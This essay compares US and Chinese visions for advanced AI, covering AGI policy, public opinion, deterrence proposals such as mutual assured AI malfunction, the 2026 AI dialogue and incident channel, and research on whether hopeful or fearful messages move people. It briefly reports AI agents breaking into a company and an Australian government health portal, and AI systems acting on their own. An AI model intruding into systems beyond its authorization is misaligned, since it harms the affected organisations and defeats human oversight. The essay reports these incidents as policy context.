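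AI Plus covers more than adoption. The State Council also wants basic research, new model architectures, better AI chips and breakthroughs in building very large computing clusters, all of which a country would need to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes an ordinary chatbot. English-speaking readers can therefore mistake a Chinese policy on general-purpose AI for an AGI programme, or the reverse.

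Chinese companies are clearer about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has told interviewers that his company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI his company's main aim in February 2025, and that September he described a path beyond it to superintelligence. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $55 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. Like Sam Altman's essays, these are statements by company leaders, and an AGI goal may help a company attract investors and engineers. But anyone who treats Altman's essays as proof that America is racing to AGI should give Wu's speeches the same weight as evidence about China.

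The contrast between the two countries is much weaker when governments are compared with governments and companies with companies. Neither government made AGI a goal in its main AI policy of 2025, and leading companies in both countries say they are pursuing it. The clearest remaining difference is that American companies have a much larger supply of advanced chips, partly because the US government restricts what China can buy. This lets them take the risk of enormous training runs.

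It is hard to tell whether China prefers diffusion or is settling for it because it lacks chips. A country that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might publish much the same plan as a country with no interest in AGI. For example, an analyst might start with even odds that China is secretly racing to build AGI. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance that China would publish a plan without an AGI goal if it were not racing, and a 60 percent chance that it would do so if it were, to avoid provoking tighter controls. After reading AI Plus, she should put the chance that China is not racing at about 61 percent (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.60). That is a small change from 50 percent, and evidence about spending, chips and secret projects should change her estimate more.

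Misjudging whether China is racing toward superintelligence could harm the United States in either direction. In Sullivan and Feldman's World Two, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is not racing, so the United States could slow down by itself to let safety work catch up. In World One, where China is racing, slowing down would require a fragile agreement with Beijing. If Washington wrongly believes China is racing, it may run a dangerous race alone, and if it wrongly believes China is not, it may lose a lead it thought was safe. Sullivan and Feldman also expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence first, so a preference for diffusion today is a poor guide to what Beijing would do then.

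The word "diffusion" adds to the confusion, because Sullivan and Feldman use it mainly for the spread of a country's AI systems abroad, while AI Plus emphasizes use at home. The United States could win the contest for foreign customers while its own hospitals and small firms fall behind in using AI. People could then disagree about which country was ahead in diffusion and both be right, because they meant different things by the word.

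### What the public thinks

In surveys, people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, reported in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. In a November 2025 poll by Edelman, a public relations firm, 87 percent in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

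Ipsos interviews people online and warns that its respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. This probably inflates the Chinese figure, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the sample accurately represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought AI does more good than harm, the national figure would still be about 42 percent, slightly above the American one.

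Insincere answers are harder to correct for. A respondent in China may hesitate to criticise a technology the government promotes, or may have read little criticism of it because censors limit what newspapers and websites publish. Neither poll can separate these effects from real enthusiasm. Much of the enthusiasm is plausibly real, since many Chinese adults have seen their incomes rise along with new technology for most of their lives. Many Americans associate new technology with lost factory jobs and, more recently, with social media.

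The answers are also weak evidence of what people think about the futures that company leaders describe. Someone in China can like a translation app without endorsing superintelligence, and someone in the United States can distrust chatbots and still want AI to cure cancer. Both polls were taken before the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, which could have changed opinion in either country.

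Public opinion limits the two governments in different ways. If an American president ignores public distrust of AI, his party may lose the next election, and that distrust may help explain why the administration puts workers at the centre of its plan. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they worry about unrest, and large-scale unemployment among young graduates could weaken the enthusiasm for AI that the public reports in surveys.

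### What the visions leave out

Both governments write much more about the benefits of AI than about the freedom of the people who will live with it. AI Plus calls for better laws and ethical codes, but it does not describe how a resident could refuse an AI system, challenge its decision or keep her conversations with an AI companion from the police. This omission matters more in China than elsewhere because the state is so prominent in its vision. The society AI Plus describes could be healthier, safer and more convenient than today's and still give people no way to object.

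The White House promises to protect free speech, and David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, spoke of avoiding "Orwellian" uses. But its plan has no rules on how the police or intelligence agencies may use AI on Americans, although it predicts that they will want to use it with their most sensitive data. The plan also urges the military to make automation permanent wherever it works, as quickly as possible. Permanently automating supply orders saves money, but doing the same with the selection of targets could cause the military to lose officers who know how to do the job and might refuse an unlawful order.

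The greatest gap concerns power after victory. The White House compares the AI race to the space race, which had an obvious end because everyone could see who reached the Moon first, but its plan names no event that would end the AI race. The plan includes Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which a country can never finish securing because a rival may always catch up. An official who accepted this aim could never say that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down.

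The administration also does not explain which Americans would hold this power. Under the September accord, directors of the company that built a frontier system oversee it. They may be independent of the company's managers, but voters cannot remove them. China's documents assume that the Communist Party will continue to lead, and they do not address whether anyone could still hold the Party to account if AI monitored citizens and did their work.

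Sullivan and Feldman come closest to confronting the problem. They recognise that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it might have little time to decide whether to stop other countries from following. Stopping them could mean sabotage or war, but otherwise the country could lose the lead it had taken so many risks to gain. They want the government to have a plan ready for each of their eight worlds, but they do not say whether the president could decide alone or whether Congress or any ally would have a say.

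## Could the United States and China both accept one future?

The United States and China each want a future in which they lead, so they will probably never have the same first choice. They could still both find another future tolerable. A hypothetical example shows when both would accept one.

| Future | Score for Washington | Score for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States dominates AI | 10 | 0 |
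| China dominates AI | 0 | 10 |
| Neither dominates, and both accept some limits | 7 | 7 |

Both governments rank the future with limits second, so whether they accept it depends on what they expect to get by holding out for their first choice. Suppose that refusing the limits starts a race that one side must win, and that each government values winning at 10, the limits at 7 and losing at 0. If Washington gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 6 to it and it accepts the limits. At 80 percent, the race is worth 8 and it refuses. The same applies to Beijing. If the two agree on the odds, both accept the limits as long as neither has more than a 70 percent chance of winning. If each gives itself an 80 percent chance, both refuse, although at least one of them must be overestimating its chances.

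Now suppose that the race also has a one-in-four chance of ending in a disaster, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control, which both governments score at 0. A government that expects an 80 percent chance of winning if the race avoids disaster now values racing at 0.75 × 0.8 × 10 = 6, so even two governments this overconfident accept the limits. To prefer the race, either would have to believe that its chance of winning without a disaster was above about 93 percent.

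Rivals can come to accept the same future without approving of each other's goals if they become less sure of winning or more afraid of racing. But a breakthrough that convinced one side it was about to win could end an agreement that both had kept for years. What each side gains and gives up under a proposal therefore matters, but so does what could later change its mind.

### Coexistence in the 2030s

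The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, looked for a future both countries could accept. In *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) worried that pessimism was reinforcing itself. A government that expects war takes steps to protect itself, its rival treats those steps as a threat, and war becomes more likely. Officials who wanted to escape this spiral had no realistic picture of a calmer relationship to aim for. They therefore asked for "positive but realistic" futures. A future in which Beijing dropped its claim to Taiwan, for example, would please Washington, but few people would consider it realistic.

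Evan Medeiros, one of the contributors, considers scenarios ranging from a "global condominium", in which the two powers would manage world affairs together, to war. Christopher Chivvis, who led the project, describes a future between those extremes. In it, the two economies are roughly equal by the mid-2030s, and trade causes less friction, though the countries may trade less. A rough military balance in East Asia makes nuclear arms control possible. At best, the two governments also cooperate on climate change, global health and norms for AI.

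This future depends on a bargain in which the United States accepts China's continued growth and near equality between the two powers in East Asia. In return, China gives up its ambition to replace the United States as the world's leading power, and reassures it of this. China also gets a larger role in the world. It keeps its claim to Taiwan and does not renounce force, but it stops intensifying its efforts to change the island's status by force.

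The bargain would probably fail over Taiwan, since it leaves the dispute unsettled and both militaries nearby. Taylor Fravel and Eric Heginbotham suggest that American forces in the region should be able to survive and defeat an attack but not be built mainly to launch one. For example, missiles that could sink an invasion fleet would alarm Beijing less than bombers that could reach Chinese cities.

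Chivvis thought the separation of the two countries' technology industries might reach its limits by the 2030s and then cause less tension. That still looks some way off. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

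Some of the project's contributors are sceptical. Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, surveys the main theories in his field and finds no reason to expect that peace will last, although he thinks some policies make it more likely. Stephen Wertheim observes that competitive coexistence might seem the logical choice for Washington, but that Americans may be more comfortable with the familiar ideas of the Cold War. Chivvis concedes that the relationship could get worse, but argues that coexistence is possible and that it would be dangerous not to try.

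That is a good reason to describe such a future, but the project does not set out a specific path to détente. All 14 contributors also work at American or British institutions, so they can only estimate what Beijing would accept. Mont Fleur had a similar weakness, because an important dissenting party was missing, but several of the South African rivals did take part.

### Restraint instead of sabotage

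Carnegie's bargain assumes two roughly equal powers. AI could upset that balance if either government came to believe that the other was about to build superintelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each country would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner a monopoly on power, and fear of sabotage would discourage both from seeking one.

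In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that these threats would be unconvincing and dangerous. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies would struggle to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A government might therefore start a war because it misread a rival's training run.

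Michael Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and they could coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and invest enough not to fall decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by protecting infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, and dispersing and hardening its data centres. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". The idea borrows from the Cold War, when neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation.

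Both sides would fear a surprise attack somewhat less, and both could keep building AI. Each would give up the option of sabotaging a rival that was pulling ahead. This would be a greater loss for the weaker side, because sabotage might be its last resort. If China expected to stay behind, it would probably want something in return, such as limits on how the United States could use its lead. Mazarr suggests that Washington show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it does not appear intent on subjugating others, but he writes mainly about American strategy and does not work out what terms China would want.

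The promise would also be hard to verify. If a large Chinese training run failed and the engineers couldn't find the cause, Beijing might not know whether it was a bug or an American cyberattack. If it wrongly blamed an attack, the agreement might collapse even though nobody had broken it. Mazarr's other measures make this problem worse in one respect, because a country that hides and disperses its AI systems to protect them also makes it harder for its rival to see that it is behaving well. Plan A would require the opposite, since its inspectors need to find every large data centre.

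A strong argument for resilience is that it helps whether or not China cooperates. Mazarr expects the dangers of the transition to arrive as a series of separate incidents, some caused by AI systems acting on their own. The attack on Hugging Face was such an incident, and better cybersecurity would have helped there, unlike a threat to bomb data centres.

### Three kinds of rivalry

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute asks how the rivalry will decide whose values AI carries. He finds three answers that American leaders tend to assume without stating. Some expect the winner's values to spread along with its power. Others see a contest to export AI systems with values built in, and others hope for rules that the two countries develop together. Drexel is advising the United States rather than proposing a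 settlement, but the tolerability test can still distinguish between his models.

| Model | What both sides could gain | What each would give up | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway dominance | Nothing, since only the winner gains | The loser gives up most of its influence | A rival that keeps catching up |
| Encoded values | Each runs AI its own way at home and competes for customers abroad | The hope of converting the other, and some business with it | One side's systems crowding out the other's, or spreading surveillance |
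| Emergent control regimes | Less danger from weapons and misuse that threaten both | Some freedom to build or use AI | Cheating, or a suspicion that the rules are a trap |

The two countries could not both accept breakaway dominance, because the loser would have every reason to fight it. They could both accept encoded values if each government cared mostly about its own territory. China already requires AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", and Washington could tolerate that inside China more easily than in a hospital network in Kenya. Drexel would not be content with each government keeping to its own territory. He warns that Chinese "smart cities" are spreading surveillance tools across the developing world, and he wants the United States to compete much harder there.

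He complains that his own side lacks "a clear, affirmative vision of what American AI should be for" and proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to develop one. He cites the internet as a warning. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but the Chinese government still turned it into a tool of censorship. If he is right, a country that builds the best AI cannot assume that others will adopt its values along with the technology.

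Agreements to control specific technologies come closest to a future both countries could accept. Washington and Moscow remained enemies in the decades after 1945, yet they agreed to nuclear test bans, inspections and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody could have predicted those agreements in 1945. Drexel sees possibilities in rules for autonomous weapons and for AI-assisted editing of human genes. Both sides would give up something they might want. If both armies needed a person to approve their weapons' decisions, for example, each would lose some speed but have less to fear from the other's machines.

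Drexel recommends these rules partly as a way to beat China. He notes that American offers of peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s pushed the Soviet Union into expensive projects abroad, and that limits on the number of weapons helped the United States gain an advantage in quality. A Chinese official who read this might conclude that any American proposal was a trap, though the Soviet Union did sign such agreements. An agreement can help one side more than the other and still be tolerable to both if each prefers it to no agreement.

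### Is a lead the only safe outcome?

Many American officials would say the safest future is one in which the United States stays ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that President Trump repeated in November that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Beijing could make the same argument about American models, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

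There are reasonable arguments for seeking a lead in AI. If two governments promise to show restraint and one breaks the promise, only the other is held back. A country that is well ahead can also slow down for safety without losing its lead. And if advanced AI gives its first owner overwhelming power, people who value elections and free speech have good reason to care which government gets it first.

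Drexel and Mazarr reply that a decisive lead is unlikely. Drexel estimates that Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones and operate at much lower cost. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which many of the bomb's developers expected to last, ended after four years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. For example, a system might transform programming years before it transforms biology. On this view, neither country would suddenly find that it had lost.

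How convincing this is depends on how fast AI could improve itself. Suppose one country fully automates AI research six months before the other, and research then goes ten times as fast. The leader would make what used to be five years of progress before its rival began to catch up, so a lead of months could matter a great deal. Mazarr thinks such a jump is unlikely, and Drexel says many researchers do too. But Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which suggests that governments should not rule it out.

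But a sudden jump would not make the leader safe, because developers would have the least time to check what their systems were doing and a frightened rival would have the most reason to attack. Drexel and Mazarr's reply is therefore strongest if progress is gradual, but the case for relying on a lead is weak even if progress is sudden. A moderate lead could still be useful for defence, as Bessent says. That does not require dominance, and it is compatible with an agreement about shared dangers.

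### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the two governments on AI began modestly. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesman as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York in September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

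Beijing called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman was still speaking of artificial intelligence days later. The two sides also count the meetings differently, since the American administration described the talks due in November as inaugural.

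The names probably do no harm for now, since they let each leader present the same talks at home in his own terms, as rivals often need to. The meaning of "incident" matters more. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. The company has to notice and tell Washington. Officials there have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, which then has to believe the attack was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without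 them, Washington might learn of the attack from Beijing.

According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control at all times.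 Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The military understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks what would count as human involvement under the new understanding, since a commander could approve a whole operation or each separate strike. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target on a machine's list is involved but contributes little to the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people.

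The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue due by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gives 27 November as the agreed date for the dialogue. It remains unclear whether officials met that day or, if they did, what they produced. In a column for 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This looks like a sensible subject, because each government could impose the duties on its own companies without inspecting the other's.

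So far the two governments have shown that they can agree when they have to give up almost nothing. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both judgements fit the example with the scores, because a government that expects to win can easily agree to a hotline, which doesn't slow it down, but has little reason to accept a limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so Beijing may not want a limit either.

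### Would anyone else accept it?

Other countries would benefit from almost any arrangement that makes war between the United States and China less likely, since a war would disrupt their trade and might be fought on their territory. But they have less reason to welcome an arrangement that leaves them out. For example, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on connects only the United States and China, so it would not warn Australia of another breach. The two governments could easily fix this by promising to alert any country that an incident affects.

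A broader settlement would be harder for others to accept. Under Carnegie's bargain, Taiwan would still face a government that claims it and has not renounced force. Its people might prefer this to war, but they would have had no part in the deal. Countries that buy AI from abroad could also lose if the powers divided the world into separate markets. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, quotes a Chinese spokeswoman who objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. Beijing says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, though it has been willing to negotiate the incident channel with Washington alone.

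The nuclear precedent suggests that other countries want something in return. When the United States promoted peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s, it offered them help with reactors. A comparable offer today might include computing power for their hospitals and universities, or a role in testing powerful models. Plan A pays foreigners a dividend but gives most of their governments almost no vote, and those governments could reasonably ask for both the dividend and a real vote.

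Citizens of the two powers may object for different reasons. A government can keep AI under human control and still use it against its own people. Both governments could do this without breaking their agreement or giving each other a reason to complain.

Some Americans also think human control will become impossible if development continues. Alexandr Wang, who helped devise MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it is hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. People who agree with her would find even a stable managed rivalry intolerable, and they can vote for candidates who would end it. Chinese citizens have no such vote, so Beijing could accept a future on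 their behalf without learning whether they agree.

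## Do hopeful visions move people to act?

American voters could help preserve an agreement with China or elect people who would end it, so anyone who wants such an agreement needs to know what moves voters to act. One view is that a picture of a good future mobilises people. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests, without citing evidence, that dwelling on catastrophe can paralyse some people and that a clear aim helps them stay engaged. The opposing view is that fear works better, because people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

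Hopeful and dystopian visions may both move people to act. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a paper on the psychology of social change, argues that a dystopia can guide people much as a utopia does, by giving them a condition to avoid.

"Act" is also ambiguous. A reader may feel more hopeful, say she will write to her representative, actually write, or help to change a law. Many people who take one of these steps never take the next, so evidence that a vision changes people's intentions is only weak evidence that it changes laws.

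### Imagining an ideal society

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence for hopeful visions. In one experiment, 201 Americans recruited online answered questions about their society. Three groups first described their ideal society in writing, while a control group went straight to the questions. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to do each of five things to change society, such as donating money, volunteering or talking to their family about the need for change.

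The people who had imagined a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for the control group, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations (*d*). The average person in the utopian groups scored higher than roughly 63 percent of the control group; with no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50 percent. The effect is modest but respectable for a few minutes of writing.

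Imagining a utopia also made people less satisfied with their present society (*d* = −0.45) and less inclined to think it fair (*d* = −0.50). It did not noticeably increase their wish to escape into daydreams. A government that publishes an attractive vision of 2045 should therefore expect some citizens to become more critical of how it governs now.

The control group in this experiment wrote nothing, so the act of writing might have caused the difference. In a further experiment with 197 people, the control groups wrote about an ordinary day or their present society, and imagining a utopia again increased people's willingness to work for change.

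Fernando and colleagues also report a combined effect on willingness of 0.66, nearly twice the experimental figure of 0.34. But the combined figure includes surveys in which people who said they often think about ideal societies also said they wanted to change their own. Such people may already care more about politics, so the experimental figure is the better guide to how a vision affects its readers.

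Even that figure measures only the intentions people stated minutes after writing. Participants also wanted to change society in whatever way each preferred, so the same exercise could lead one person to campaign for a pause in AI development and another to campaign against it.

### Does a pleasant fantasy replace effort?

Research on personal goals gives a reason to be wary of hopeful visions. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues found that pleasant fantasies about one's own future can reduce effort and make success less likely. Someone who enjoys picturing herself with a degree may feel some of the satisfaction of having earned it and so study less.

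Oettingen's remedy is "mental contrasting", in which people first imagine what they want and then consider the present obstacles to it. The student would picture the degree and then think about the evenings she spends watching television. The order seems to matter. People who start with the obstacles do not gain the same motivation, perhaps because they finish on the pleasant part.

Fernando and colleagues tested this with societies instead of personal goals. Some participants described only their utopia, some described their utopia and then their present society, and others described the present first and then the utopia. Those who began with the utopia were more willing to work for change than the control groups, whether or not they went on to describe the present. Those who began with the present were no more willing than the control groups. The researchers suggest that anyone who imagines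 an ideal society automatically compares it with the real one.

This result is encouraging for people who write visions, but it does not refute Oettingen, because her group measured effort and success, while Fernando's asked about intentions. A vision could make people more eager to help and still leave them doing less. The finding about order is also shaky, because each of the five groups had only about 40 participants.

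*More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a later review by some of the same researchers, overstates the finding. It reports that putting the present first decreased people's motivation, but in the experiment it just did not raise motivation above the level of the control groups.

### Kinder people or better machines?

The content of a vision also seems to matter. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with a total of 595 people. Participants imagined the year 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. They rated how the society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology, and people's character and values.

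Only one expected difference was consistently linked to support for the change today: greater benevolence, meaning that people would be warmer and more moral. Expecting better technology or less crime was not linked to support as consistently. But people who already favour legal marijuana may imagine a kinder society because they favour it. The studies therefore suggest what supporters of a change tend to believe, and are weaker evidence that writing about kindness would win new supporters.

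Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (*Greens or space invaders*, 2020) came closer to testing this by giving people ready-made visions. One described a green city with clean energy, protected habitats and enough for everyone to avoid poverty. The other described a city where computers and robots meet nearly every need and everyone is wealthy. This second vision resembles the abundance AI company leaders promise.

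In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither vision raised average willingness to work for change, but people who liked the green city were more willing than people who disliked it. Participants could also give some or all of a $1 bonus to charity, and the more they liked the green city, the more likely they were to donate to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Liking the high-technology city had no significant effect on either willingness or donations to the Sierra Club.

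The donations are useful evidence because they are real behaviour, though they cost people a dollar at most. But they are not clear evidence that the vision caused the giving, because the researchers controlled only which city each person read about, not whether that person liked it. Environmentalists would probably have liked the green city and supported the Sierra Club anyway.

A second experiment, with 288 people, found stronger effects. People who read about the green city said they were more likely to take environmental action over the next year than those who read about the high-technology city or those in the control group. This test favoured the green city, since all the actions were environmental. But reading about the high-technology city did not make people more eager even to improve the economy, the goal the researchers thought might suit it.

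Fernando and colleagues think part of the explanation is that people who read about the green city felt more strongly that ordinary people could help create it. Readers may expect advanced technology to come from experts and to arrive whatever they themselves do. Readers also thought life in the high-technology city would be colder than their own.

Readers of a scenario that describes a future with AI mainly through cures and cheap energy may therefore find that future attractive and conclude that they don't need to do anything. The difference between the first experiment and the 2018 results also suggests that people respond better to a utopia they have written themselves than to one written by someone else. That would favour workshops over published scenarios, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

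### What fear does

Researchers know much more about fear than about hope. A "fear appeal" is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avert it, such as a poster that warns smokers about lung cancer and tells them to quit. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. They worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a lasting change of habits.

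The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that frightening messages usually paralyse people. But most of the studies measured the effect within a day, so the finding is less relevant to someone who has read about AI catastrophe every day for five years.

A newer analysis found that frightening messages had a larger effect when they said the recommended action works. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 for messages that said the action works, for instance that a vaccine prevents tetanus, and 0.18 for those that left this out. Telling people that the action was easy made no clear difference.

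This analysis is not fully independent of the earlier one, since it reuses about half of the earlier sample and the two share an author. The effect also varied widely by topic. About 80 percent of the messages concerned health, and the effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. The last figure, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, is probably the most relevant to AI policy. Most frightening health messages tell people how to protect themselves, but nobody can protect themselves from climate change by acting alone.

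| Evidence | What participants did | What researchers measured | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues, 2018 | Imagined their own ideal society | Stated willingness to work for change | 0.34 |
| Fernando and colleagues, 2020, first experiment | Imagined a green or a high-technology city | Small donations | No average difference between the cities |
| Bain and colleagues | Imagined 2050 after a particular change | Attitudes and intentions | Link with benevolence, not a test of cause |
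| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Received a frightening message | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Received a frightening message | Intentions and behaviour combined | 0.31 overall, 0.06 for environmental and social topics |

The table's figures of 0.34 for hope and 0.31 for fear do not show that hope is more effective. People who imagined a utopia chose its content themselves, while people in the fear studies received a message about a danger someone else had chosen. The outcomes differ too. The utopia figure reflects whether people said they wanted to change society, which commits them to very little, whereas some of the fear studies checked what people had done. When Peters and colleagues (2013) looked at behaviour alone, in eight comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín cite, the effect of fear was 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

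None of these researchers measured changes in policy. A thousand letters may not sway a legislator who has already decided how to vote. A vision can also influence policy without moving the public, as Mont Fleur seems to have done through a few people who later held office.

### Why loss aversion does not settle it

The theoretical case for fear rests on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If losses weigh twice as much, a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 to them, so most people would refuse it even though it pays $25 on average.

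There are three problems with inferring that "AI could destroy what you have" would move people more than "AI could give you something wonderful".

The reference point for loss aversion can move. Someone whose father has dementia, and who has come to expect a cure from AI by 2032, will experience a slowdown as a loss. A hopeful vision can create this expectation, so loss aversion may help such a vision move people to act.

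Prospect theory also predicts that people who face a sure loss often gamble to avoid it. An official who believes his country is about to lose the AI race may therefore accept a more dangerous training run. A message that frightens him about losing could produce the reckless policy it was meant to prevent.

The most serious problem is that one person's political action rarely decides the outcome. Suppose a voter spends an evening writing to her representative about AI. She values a good outcome as much as 1,000 evenings, and her letter improves its chances by one in a million. The letter is then worth 0.001 evenings to her, or 0.002 if she regards a bad outcome as a loss and so gives it twice the weight. Both figures are far below the one evening she spends. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, but even a hundredfold exaggeration would raise the larger figure to only 0.2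 evenings.

She may write anyway because she thinks it is her duty, because her friends are writing, or because she believes many letters together will count. A message that strengthens one of these reasons could do more to motivate her than one that makes the loss more vivid. This fits the evidence that people respond more when they believe a remedy works or that ordinary people can contribute.

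One extension of prospect theory to persuasion has also failed a test. Some researchers reasoned that warnings about losses make people more willing to take risks, and that cancer screening is a risk because it may bring bad news, so fear should work especially well at getting people screened. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such advantage. The result shows that predictions about persuasive messages can be unreliable when they are drawn from a theory of gambles, though it doesn't refute the theory's account of gambles themselves.

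### How much carries over to AI

Public opinion on AI can help show what a message should address. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the answers of 330 people chosen to resemble the American population. The most common fear was fewer jobs, with 144 mentions, nearly three times as many as AI becoming uncontrollable (49). The most common hope was better social services, such as medical care (74), while only 22 mentions were of more jobs. A vision that promises better hospitals therefore leaves out the most common fear unless it also explains how people will earn a living.

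Counting people's fears does not show which of them would make people act. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) instead uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to relate perceptions of risk and trust in AI, companies and government to support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced kinds. A survey like this can show that worried people favour regulation, but not that a worrying message would create new supporters, because somebody who already dislikes technology companies may be both more worried and keener on regulating them.

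A proper test would randomly assign people to see a hopeful message, a frightening one, both or neither, then check weeks later who had contacted a representative. It might have to be large, because an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect requires about 140 people in each group if the effect is 0.34, but about 4,400 if it is 0.06.

Until researchers have good results of this kind, the general lesson about remedies probably applies to AI better than any of the numbers do. But the lesson is hard to apply, because nobody can honestly say that a letter to Congress prevents an AI takeover the way a doctor can say that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Experts disagree about whether even a treaty would prevent one. A writer who exaggerates the remedy may persuade more readers to send letters at first but lose their trust later.

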